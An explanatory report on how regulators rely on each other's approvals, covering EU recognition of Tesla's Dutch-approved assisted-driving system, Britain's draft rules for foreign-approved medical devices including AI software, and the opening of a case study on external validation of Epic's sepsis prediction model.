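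Two days later, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected the EU to clear the system in December, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). But Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety-related changes before an EU-wide approval. The version eventually sold across the EU may therefore differ from the one RDW tested and the one Finland accepted.

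Recognising the approval at home and voting for it in Brussels are separate decisions. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counts the 12 countries that have recognised the approval towards the 15 that Tesla needs. That is a reasonable first guess, but Finland says its recognition does not commit it to a yes vote, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*. Germany was not among the early recognisers but has promised conditional support, and it has almost a fifth of the EU's population.

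### Finland's doubts

Traficom set out its doubts in unusual detail in June, when it had not yet decided whether to recognise the approval. Its overall view of the system was still positive. It said the software often made safer decisions than a human driver, reacted faster in many situations and could manage difficult weather. Tesla's own drivers had been testing it in Finland for several years under permits from the agency, but Traficom was worried about whether ordinary drivers could supervise it on Finnish roads.

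The first concern was retaking the wheel. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can correct a mistake at once, but one driving hands-off has to reach for it first, possibly while it is turning. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip. If reaching takes half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres. The delay may not matter much on a dry, straight road, but on ice the car can lose stability before the driver has hold of the wheel. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, so drivers can't count on being prompted to take over first.

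Traficom also asked about overtaking on two-way roads. Finnish highways often have speed limits of 60 to 100 km/h, with bends and hills that block the view. The system relies on cameras and, according to Tesla's manual, does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves, but it can still start to overtake on them. If overtaking takes eight seconds and both the Tesla and an oncoming car are travelling at 100 km/h, the two cars together cover about 450 metres, so the cameras need to see at least that far. The Netherlands is flat, so it has fewer roads where a hill would hide the oncoming car.

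The third doubt was about speeding. Drivers could set the system to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, although it would not go above 120 km/h on motorways. Tesla argued that drivers needed flexibility when the software misread a limit, and that a car keeping to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding, which is very common in Finland. The same feature could therefore cause more speeding in Finland than in a country where drivers mostly obey the limits.

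Finally, the agency looked at how the Dutch assessment dealt with wear. Unlike other manufacturers, Tesla does not include regular condition inspections in its maintenance programme. The compatible cars in Finland were about two years old, so nobody could yet know from ordinary use how the system would perform in a ten-year-old car with worn suspension.

Better data on new cars in Dutch traffic would not have settled any of these doubts. Hills and ice are a form of distribution shift, habitual speeding changes how people use the software, and ageing changes the car.

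### What changed before Finland accepted the approval

In early November RDW approved several changes that Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the maximum speed setting fell from 50% above the limit to 10% above it. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on a Chinese news site. RDW announced that the name Tesla Assisted Driving now appears on the car's display and in the manual.

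Finland recognised the approval a week later. In *Teslan ajaminen rattiin koskematta on nyt sallittua Suomessa*, Pasanen (2026) reports that Tesla's changes made the recognition possible, and that Traficom said the assessment had taken Finnish winter conditions into account. Snow, slush and dirt on the cameras can still limit the system. Police in the northern city of Oulu said they might watch Tesla drivers a little more closely.

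The new settings resolve much of the doubt about speeding. On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, the maximum was 120 km/h and is now 88. A car at 120 km/h has more than twice the kinetic energy of one at 80, while a car at 88 has about a fifth more. Because of the reset, a driver also has to choose to speed on every trip, instead of changing the setting once and forgetting about it.

If the software misreads a sign and treats an 80 km/h road as a 50 km/h one, the new setting allows only 55 km/h, while the old one allowed 75, so the driver may have to step in to avoid holding up traffic. RDW judged that the changes would not harm the system's performance.

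A search found no published explanation of what resolved Traficom's other doubts, which concerned retaking the wheel, overtaking on bends and the condition of older cars. Tesla and RDW may have given good answers privately, since Traficom had spent months going through the documents with them. But another country with icy, winding roads cannot check those answers and would have to ask the same questions again.

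Traficom also said that recognising the approval in November would let customers learn the system before the hardest winter conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). This makes some sense. The agency had counted about 6,500 compatible cars in June, and BriefTea reports 8,000 to 9,000 in November, out of 2.7 million passenger cars in use. A hidden fault would therefore affect a small part of Finnish traffic at first, although other road users have not agreed to take part in a trial.

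### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark recognised the approval on 10 June, five months before Finland. This was only two months after the Dutch decision, which left little time for new road tests, so the Danish authority presumably relied mainly on RDW's documents. According to ETSC (2026), the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Such an error is a reason why a receiving authority might want somebody to drive the car locally before it decides, but one error does not show that Denmark was wrong to recognise the approval, because the driver is supposed to correct the system's mistakes.

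Sweden indicated in June that it might oppose recognition because of how the system handles speed limits. EVMagz, citing Reuters, reports that officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway questioned the system's original name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads. France and Croatia had also raised concerns about speed, though Croatia later approved the system.

Germany may have had the most influence on the final setting. In September its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, negotiated an agreement with Tesla that the system could exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that the ministry accepted small excesses because they can sometimes help traffic flow. The ministry then backed a timely EU-wide approval. A country that thinks software should never help a driver speed would still have reason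 to object.

The countries that withheld recognition therefore improved the system for everyone. Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had recognised it with the 50% setting, and their drivers were to receive the lower setting through the same software update. An authority that immediately recognises an approval gives up some of its bargaining power, especially if the manufacturer still needs its vote.

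The update also shows that a product can change after other countries have recognised its approval. RDW decided that the approval did not need to be amended and informed the nine other countries that had recognised it by then, 凤凰网 reports. Few people would complain about this change, because it made the car slower. But if a later update let the system overtake more aggressively, the other countries would have to rely on RDW to notice any new danger on their roads as well as on Dutch ones.

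### What the Dutch tests covered

In June, after questions in the Dutch parliament, the authority published RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Officials carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

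Most of that distance must have come from Tesla's vehicles, because even at an average of 60 km/h, 3,000 hours of testing would cover only 180,000 kilometres, a tenth of the total. RDW says it checked how Tesla had collected the data and that its experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. These checks are much better than accepting a manufacturer's summary, but they are not the same as collecting the data independently.

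Tesla had earlier reported more than one million kilometres of internal testing in 17 European countries, and later 1.6 million test kilometres (heise online, *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*), so some of the evidence came from outside the Netherlands. In a letter of 16 April, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked whether RDW had tested the system in other member states and how it knew that the system was equally safe in all of them. A search found no published results broken down by country. The total distance alone doesn't show how many kilometres were driven on each kind of road, and a million kilometres on Spanish motorways would provide very little evidence about overtaking on a winding road in Finland.

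RDW compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but lacked the system. This comparison is sensible because it avoids crediting the software with the benefits of features new cars already have, such as automatic emergency braking. It is also close to ETSC's question of whether hands-off assistance adds any safety beyond the features EU law already requires. ETSC cites research by IIHS-HLDI, an American group funded by insurers, that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

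The comparison may still be biased by who drove the test vehicles. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers did the testing, and they probably watch the system more carefully than a commuter who has used it for six months. If Tesla's drivers also drove the other test vehicles, the comparison was between professionals with the system and ordinary owners without it. It is unclear from the published explanation whether RDW adjusted for this.

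It also doesn't give the results of the comparison. RDW says it cannot always provide details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", crediting its strict monitoring of the driver, but in June it said only "at least as safe". The weaker wording is closer to the legal test, but outsiders can't tell which description the data support without seeing the numbers.

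### The dispute over Tesla's American statistics

Tesla itself says collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre when the system is on than when people drive manually, according to GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*. ETSC relates that Reuters reported in June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. Shortly afterwards, RDW explained its own tests, stressing that it had used European driving data and had not relied solely on information from the manufacturer.

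A comparison with manual driving can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because people choose where to switch the system on. In an invented example, cars have one collision per million kilometres on motorways and five in cities, with or without the system. If 90% of the distance driven with the system is on motorways, its rate is 1.4 collisions per million kilometres. If only 30% of manual driving is on motorways, the manual rate is 3.8. The system would appear almost three times as safe as a human driver, although it prevented no collisions. Any comparison per kilometre has to account for where each kind of driving takes place.

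It also matters how the company counts a crash that happens just after the driver takes over. If it attributes such crashes to manual driving, the system will look safer because its mistakes won't count against it when a driver tries to correct them and still crashes.

RDW said in April that the American and European versions were "NOT comparable", because their software and functions differ. That is a good reason not to use American statistics to approve the European version, but it also makes it harder to cite American failures as evidence against that version. US federal authorities are investigating the system for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras are not working properly. ETSC asks why European countries should adopt a system that is under investigation, and RDW's statement is a partial answer.

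It is only a partial answer because the two versions may still share weaknesses. Camera warnings are particularly important in Finland, where slush can cover a camera within minutes. The American investigation identifies a fault to test for in the European software, although it does not establish that the software has it. Traficom itself cited experience from other markets when it said the system could handle difficult weather, so it should be equally willing to consider bad results from abroad.

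### What 24 million kilometres can show

In its June explanation, RDW says that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval, without any "relevant incidents". The distance makes this more informative than a bare statement that nothing went wrong. But RDW doesn't define "relevant incident" there, or say whether the system was on for all of those kilometres.

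That is about 600 kilometres per car over roughly ten weeks. By the rule of three, no incidents in 24 million kilometres is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 8 million kilometres. That would be an excellent record for minor crashes, but it shows almost nothing about deaths because they are so rare. If ordinary drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, which is about the right order of magnitude for a country with safe roads, they would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million kilometres without one. With a system that tripled the risk, the chance would still be 70%.

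The other missing number is how often drivers took over. Traficom says the system controls risk mainly through the driver's active supervision, so the Dutch record, like Utah's, reflects how the software and a human performed together.

Takeovers matter because two systems with the same crash record can differ in how safe they are on other roads. Suppose that over 24 million kilometres, one system makes 2,400 dangerous mistakes and drivers miss one in 1,000 of them, while another makes 24 and drivers miss one in ten. Both would have about 2.4 crashes, so an authority that saw only the crash record could not tell them apart. If both were then used on icy roads, where drivers noticed just as many mistakes but corrected 5% of them too late, the first system would have about 120 more crashes over the same distance and the second about one more.

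Takeovers are also an imperfect measure, because nervous drivers may take over when nothing is wrong and inattentive drivers may not take over when they should. An authority would want to know why drivers intervened and on what kind of road. Even so, a few months of driving would produce thousands of takeovers to study and perhaps no serious crashes.

### Monitoring in the other countries

RDW is temporarily requiring Tesla to report every month instead of once a year. The regulator analyses data on the system's operation and safety, and may investigate further or impose measures on the company. With monthly reports, RDW should notice a sudden problem much sooner than with annual ones, especially after a software update.

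It is less certain how this works outside the Netherlands. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would do the monitoring and analysis for countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered that if something happened in such a country, it would discuss it with the authorities there. That covers a serious crash that everyone knows about, but RDW didn't say who would notice a slow rise in near misses on Estonian roads, where there are few cars and each month's data might look unremarkable.

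ETSC points out that Europe also has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board for road crashes. On 24 June, the board began investigating a crash in which a Tesla, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. If a similar crash happened in Belgium, it is unclear who would lead a technical investigation or tell the other countries what it found. ETSC draws a comparison with aviation, where one faulty component may mean that every aircraft of the same type is at risk. The comparison applies well to software because thousands of cars run the same version.

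### Waiting or recognising early

In June, ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of every member state that had not yet recognised the Dutch approval. It urged them to wait for public answers to its questions and for published evidence from real roads. ETSC had also objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single national approval. ETSC worries most about overreliance. A driver who has watched the software work perfectly for months may stop paying attention, and a test programme with alert drivers would never reveal this. The US safety board recently concluded that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

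The argument for early recognition is that delay means some avoidable crashes, if Traficom is right that the system could reduce accidents caused by human error. Use in more countries would also provide more varied evidence, including from winter driving, which the Netherlands can hardly provide. Recognition also keeps the main safeguard, because the driver remains responsible. Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla's self-driving system for its roads* stresses this responsibility in reporting Estonia's decision. But legal responsibility only protects other people if drivers pay attention, and ETSC finds the evidence weakest on that point.

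How long a country should wait depends on the evidence it wants. Tesla would need about 600 million kilometres without a death to show that the system has fewer than one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres. At the pace of the first ten weeks, Dutch drivers would take almost five years to cover that distance. Few governments would wait that long, and the software would have changed many times by then.

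Evidence on attention, takeovers and camera failures could be available within months. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports that ETSC asked specifically for safety evidence from Dutch roads, and much of it may already be in the monthly reports that Tesla sends to RDW. Publishing takeovers by road type and weather would reveal little about how the software works, but it would let Sweden judge the system on the roads most like its own and let Finland compare results from its first winter with the Dutch ones.

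## Britain's plan to accept medical devices approved abroad

Britain plans to accept foreign approvals for most kinds of medical device under standing rules, whereas each country that accepted Tesla's Dutch approval was judging one product. In May 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, published draft regulations that would open a shorter route to market for devices already authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia. The plan concerns ordinary approvals, not sandbox results. The MHRA also runs a regulatory sandbox in the strict sense, the AI Airlock, for medical devices that use AI.

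The draft covers England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a device sold there needs the EU's CE mark, as the law firm Reed Smith points out.

### Three routes to market

Under the domestic route, all but the lowest-risk devices need an assessment by an approved body, an organisation designated to check devices against British rules. A foreign authorisation would replace most of that assessment. Casus Consulting's *UK draft regulation new UKCA requirements international reliance* (2026) describes three routes, which depend on the device's British risk class. Most devices are classed from I (lowest risk) to III, and tests on samples such as blood from A to D.

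| Route | Main devices covered | What happens before sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple Class I devices and non-sterile Class A tests, but no software | The manufacturer declares that it qualifies and registers the device |
| 2 | Sterile or measuring Class I devices, most devices in Classes IIa to III, and most other tests up to Class C | An approved body makes a short check and issues a certificate |
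| 3 | Software in Classes IIa to III, Class I software that measures something, Class D tests, and some devices cleared by comparison with an earlier one | An approved body makes further checks and issues a certificate |

For Routes 2 and 3, the approved body confirms that the foreign authorisation exists, the device is in the right British class, the monitoring plan meets British rules and the safety record shows no emerging serious risk. The manufacturer doesn't have to submit the full technical file or the clinical evaluation that the domestic route requires. Routes 2 and 3 are a form of reliance, although an approved body makes the decision instead of a government agency. Route 1 is close to automatic recognition, because nobody in Britain examines the device before it goes on sale.

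The draft excludes companion diagnostics (tests that help decide whether a particular medicine suits a patient), devices packaged with a medicine and many products made with human or animal tissue. It also excludes devices that Australia registered on the basis of another country's approval, such as Japan's or Singapore's. This last exclusion is sensible because, without it, a British body could rely on an Australian decision that relied on a Singaporean one, which might have rested on an American approval. Three later authorities would seem to have confirmed the American judgement, although only the American authority had examined the evidence in full.

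### Who can refuse a device

In its 2024 *Statement of policy intent*, the MHRA kept the power to reject an application if the evidence was not robust enough. The government has since replaced that policy. Under the 2026 draft, approved bodies are mainly responsible for the decision before a device goes on sale. If an approved body finds a serious risk in the safety data, it must ask the manufacturer to show that the problem has been dealt with before going any further. *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (Abreo, 2026) states that the MHRA keeps general oversight and can intervene if safety concerns arise.

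An approved body can therefore refuse a device with missing documents or a bad record. It has much less basis for refusing one that has caused no known harm but that nobody has tested on patients like those in Britain.

A certificate stops being valid if the foreign regulator suspends or cancels its authorisation, or if the manufacturer withdraws the device from that country. This partly protects Britain when the foreign regulator discovers a problem. It doesn't help if the problem is specific to Britain, because the foreign regulator would have no reason to act.

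British monitoring rules would apply to every imported device. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents, correct safety problems and review their safety data periodically. Under Routes 2 and 3, they would also have to submit up to five years of safety data from Britain and abroad. Few sandboxes could produce as much data. If 300,000 Americans had used a device and none had suffered a particular injury, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that injury's rate at about one in 100,000, provided that someone would have noticed and reported any case.

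That proviso is serious for diagnostic software because its failures can go unnoticed. A nurse usually sees an infusion pump fail, but if a program and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the software.

### How the draft treats software and AI

The MHRA has changed its plans for AI devices more than once. In 2024 it planned to review the data used to train and test them, and to exclude any software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by comparing it with an earlier product. By the end of that year it had dropped these requirements. According to Burges Salmon's *MHRA consultation on medical device reforms*, the agency also no longer intended to define AI as a separate category of device.

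The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) then extended the plan to software cleared by comparison with another product, provided the two showed "entire equivalence". Of 287 respondents, 59% supported extending the plan to such software and to certain implants, and 19% opposed it. Some opponents wanted more scrutiny of software that uses AI, while others thought the equivalence test was already too strict.

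The 2026 draft has no separate route for AI. It treats an AI device as software and requires the manufacturer to disclose at registration that the device contains AI. The most useful safeguard is that manufacturers of any software in Route 3 must compare the intended patients, users and setting in the country of approval with those in Great Britain, and show that any differences will not harm safety or performance. They may also submit a plan for future software changes, which the approved body accepts if the foreign regulator has accepted it.

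This comparison addresses the right problem but has two weaknesses. The first is that it covers the patients for whom the manufacturer intends the device, who may be quite different from those on whom it was tested. Suppose a company sells a program that spots strokes on brain scans, and describes its users in both countries as emergency doctors treating adults. Because the descriptions match, the company might report no difference, even if every scan in its test came from two hospitals in Texas.

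The other weakness is that Casus Consulting's list of what an approved body must confirm omits whether the comparison is right. A careful assessor might check it anyway, and the government's promised guidance on software could make this an explicit duty.

Some software may never undergo the comparison. In *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects most stand-alone medical software to remain in Class I in Great Britain, whereas the EU generally puts it in Class IIa. Route 1 excludes software, and Route 3 accepts Class I software only if it has a measuring function. Class I software without one therefore seems to have no reliance route. Its manufacturer would have to use the domestic route, which for Class I devices generally means declaring its own compliance. The draft has no rule specific to software, so much will depend on how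 the MHRA applies the general rules to programs that diagnose disease.

### Devices with an EU mark

The three routes do not cover EU approvals, which matter more to British hospitals at present. Over 90% of the devices registered for use in Great Britain carry a CE mark. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that it plans to indefinitely accept devices that comply with the EU's current regulations, without further British review before sale. Law (2026) reports in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* that this effectively shelves a plan to require a separate British mark for such devices by 2030.

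EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) gives the results of the consultation. Of 1,056 respondents, 608 supported recognising all the devices in question, 335 opposed it, and 102 wanted to limit it to devices that British rules put in the same or a lower risk class. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad recognition. The government acknowledged concerns about who would be accountable for safety if nobody in Britain reviewed the devices.

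Together, the two plans would treat similar products differently. An American company with a program for reading chest scans would have to compare American and British patients, but a German competitor with a CE mark would not. German patients and hospitals may well resemble British ones more closely than American ones do, but a CE mark doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the program in Germany or Britain.

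Indefinite recognition could also commit Britain to rules that the EU has yet to write. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some medical software down to Class I. If that happens and Britain keeps recognising the CE mark, software that no outside body has assessed could enter both markets. The MHRA had proposed an extra step for devices that fall into a higher class in Britain than in the EU. Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026) reports that such devices, including software, would have needed a full British assessment if their makers had only declared their own compliance in the EU. It is unclear how much of this safeguard remains in the October plan.

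### When the rules could start

A search found no sign that ministers had laid the draft regulations before Parliament by early December 2026, or that Parliament had passed them. In March slides for IMDRF (2026), British officials aimed to lay them in the third quarter, with possible debates in the fourth and the rules in force in 2027.

That date is still possible for the general rules, which would start about six months after ministers make the regulations, but it is no longer realistic for the reliance routes. Trotter and Read (2026) explain in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* that these routes would begin 18 months after the regulations are made, so they would not open until June 2028 even if ministers made the regulations this December. Latham & Watkins also expects 2028. Reed Smith's forecast that American devices would benefit from 2027 now looks too early.

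Recognising CE marks requires separate legislation. The MHRA wants it in place before 30 June 2028, the earliest of the current deadlines for CE-marked devices.

The rules for AI could change in the meantime. In September a commission of doctors, patients and other experts published 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government accepted all of them, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026). Ministers are also seeking powers to create a licence, issued by the MHRA itself, for devices that use the domestic route. The MHRA says its policy on foreign approvals is unchanged, but it would be odd if a British AI device needed a licence from the regulator while an American one needed only a certificate from an approved body.

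### What an American clearance proves

"FDA-approved" can refer to three different decisions. In a 510(k) clearance, the FDA agrees that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests or tests on a set of stored scans are often sufficient. Nearly all AI devices on the American market were cleared this way.

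A De Novo decision is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The FDA judges the device on its own benefits and risks, and sets requirements, such as particular performance tests, for other devices of the same type. Later products can use it as their predicate. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as many implants. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually takes a clinical trial.

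A country that accepts a 510(k) clearance therefore accepts the comparison behind it, and may never have assessed the predicate. The predicate may have its own predicate, and so on. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains for AI products in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third of the AI devices descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain.

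Small losses can accumulate in such a chain. Suppose a program finds 90% of tumours, and each of five successors finds two percentage points fewer than the one before. In a test on 300 scans with tumours, a two-point gap is about the size of ordinary chance variation, so each successor could look equivalent to its predicate, yet the last would find only 80%. Developers often improve on older products, but comparing each product with its immediate predecessor is a poor way to detect a slow decline.

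The British draft does ask for more than the American test. The two devices must be comparable in technical, biological and clinical terms, with no clinically significant difference in safety or performance unless it is an improvement. An approved body would have to check the comparison in a 510(k) file against these criteria. (For some devices other than software, the published summary lists both Route 2 and Route 3, so it is uncertain which of them would face this check.)

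The equivalence criteria suit a hip implant better than a neural network. Two implants of the same shape and alloy should behave alike, but two networks with the same design can make different mistakes if their developers trained them on different scans. Even two perfectly equivalent programs could both do badly on the scanners that British hospitals use.

### The evidence behind cleared AI devices

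In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and explicitly stated that no such study had been done for another 24%.

Among the 505 devices with a study, only 41 (8%) had a prospective one, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases. Twelve had a randomised trial. Separate results for men and women were available for 29%, and results by age for 23%.

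Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked at 691 FDA-cleared AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The summaries left out the study design for 47% of devices and demographic information for 96%. An authority could hardly ever use these summaries for the reweighting described earlier, which adjusts the results to match its own population.

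The number of test sites is just as important, but the clearest data on it are older. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) found no public report of multi-site testing for 93 of 130 devices. The tests of 126 devices used only data that hospitals had already collected.

All three surveys counted only what the public summaries reported. The FDA sees more than it publishes, so some of these devices were probably tested better than the figures suggest, and a device may perform well even if its summary has gaps. But under the British plan, the approved body wouldn't receive the full technical file either. Unless the manufacturer volunteered the details or the assessor demanded them, Britain would rely on the FDA's judgement without knowing which patients it was based on.

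### Whether approvals are equivalent

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) published the best-known comparison of American and European approvals, *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States*. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

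Of the 232 devices that Europe had approved first, including those never approved in the US, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 devices approved first in the US. After adjusting for factors such as device type and company size, the researchers estimated that the European-first group had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls of the American-first group. The plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because few American-first devices had problems.

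The study is good evidence that two respected systems could approve devices with different safety records. It doesn't show that European regulators caused the difference. Companies may have taken their riskier or less finished products to Europe first because approval was easier there, and an alert can result from good monitoring as well as from a bad device. The EU has also since replaced the rules these devices were approved under with stricter ones, and the study covered implants and other hardware much more than software.

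The findings still raise doubts about the British plan, which applies its lightest checks to devices approved in the EU. A defender of the plan could fairly argue that the stricter EU rules have removed the difference. Testing that would require repeating the study with devices approved under the new rules, including AI devices.

Hwang and colleagues also found published results from the main clinical trials for only 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations. So for about half of these devices, a doctor or regulator in a third country could not have read the trial results in a journal.

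### The AI Airlock

The MHRA has learned about many of these problems from its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, which it launched in spring 2024 to work through difficult questions about AI devices with their makers. *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) describes the second phase, which ended in May 2026. Its seven participants included developers of cancer diagnostics, a tool for detecting inherited eye disease, and software that writes notes from clinic conversations. The programme has funding until 2029.

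The report on that phase recommends that companies design their tests around realistic conditions of use and plan their monitoring from the start. According to Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou's summary, it sets no separate standard for evidence from outside the National Health Service (NHS). But realistic conditions for a device sold in Britain are those of an NHS hospital or surgery. By that standard, even a careful test in an American hospital with different scanners and more specialists on duty would be incomplete.

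The report also warns that the amount of human oversight a device needs can change over its lifetime. Imported approvals raise a similar problem because oversight can also differ between countries. If American specialists double-checked a program's results during testing, its record depends partly on their checks, but a British clinic may give the same task to a nurse with less time.

Another finding is that developers struggle to set performance thresholds that matter to patients and that a study can detect. Suppose a stroke program misses 10% of strokes in the US and 15% in Britain. A British hospital with 100 stroke patients a year would expect 15 misses instead of 10. But a 10% miss rate would also produce 15 or more misses in about 7% of years, so staff could easily blame bad luck. Ten such hospitals together would expect 150 misses instead of 100, a gap far too large to be due to chance.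 The hospitals would find this gap only if they pooled their records and someone checked each patient's final diagnosis against the program's answer.

In June the MHRA announced a sandbox in London that could do some of this. Up to ten manufacturers will use their AI devices in live clinical settings under the agency's supervision and collect evidence on safety and effectiveness. The draft regulations don't require an imported device to go through the sandbox.

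### Saving time without losing information

The case for reliance is largely about scarce time and staff. Reed Smith reports that British approved bodies are already short of capacity. When their experts repeat a competent American review, they have less time for devices nobody has assessed. Patients also lose out if a useful device arrives late or its maker decides that Britain isn't worth a separate application. Wes Streeting, as health secretary, argued in an MHRA announcement that devices from countries with trusted safety rules should not face extra "red tape or bureaucracy". The MHRA (2026) links its reforms to a government aim of making the UK one of Europe's three fastest countries for access to medical technology by 2030.

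The domestic route doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried the device on British patients either, because an approved body can accept foreign clinical data. But the full review of the technical file does give the approved body a chance to see how the manufacturer tested the device and to ask for more evidence. Under reliance, that chance depends on how seriously the approved body takes a comparison that the manufacturer has written.

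The agency replies to critics that it relies only on regulators with comparable systems and keeps British requirements for registration, monitoring and intervention. This is a good answer to the worry about careless foreign regulators, but it is less convincing about differences between populations, because the FDA can do its job perfectly without checking how a device performs in Britain. The surveys also suggest that the FDA's public documents often omit the information Britain would need to check this itself.

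Closer ties between the regulators could help. In June 2026 the MHRA and the FDA agreed to exchange liaison officers, and the two countries are exploring whether to recognise each other's device approvals. An amendment to the Health Bill now before Parliament would give the MHRA clearer powers to share information with trusted regulators abroad, subject to protections for patients and trade secrets. If the FDA can share as freely, the MHRA could ask it which hospitals supplied the test scans and how the results varied between them, which would cost far less than a second full review.

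## A sepsis alarm and an eye-screening system used outside the places that built them

Researchers have published the kind of detail about two medical AI systems that Britain would want about an imported device, including how results varied between hospitals. One is an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, which the American company Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records. The other is a Google program, used by clinics in Thailand, that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease. Neither case involves a regulatory sandbox, but in both, developers tested a system in some places and hospitals then used it in others.

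According to the technology news site Fudzilla, Google's system had a CE mark that covered Thailand but was still waiting for FDA approval at the time of the first clinic study. A search did not establish whether the FDA had ever reviewed Epic's model. Hospitals decide whether to switch it on, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

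### The first test at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and keeps updating it. The hospital chooses an operating threshold, the score at which staff get an alarm.

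Researchers usually grade such scores by their AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

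If differences in another hospital's records halved every score, the AUC would still be 0.83, but an alarm set at 4 would catch one of the two sepsis patients instead of both. A model can therefore have the same AUC at a new hospital even when its alarm threshold no longer works there.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning they tested it on patients from a place that had no part in building it. They used stored records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

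The team set the alarm threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that sepsis occurred in 7% of stays and the alarm went off in 18%. Only 12% of alarms were correct. In 1,000 typical stays, staff would get about 22 correct alarms and 158 false ones, and the software would miss 48 of the 70 patients with sepsis.

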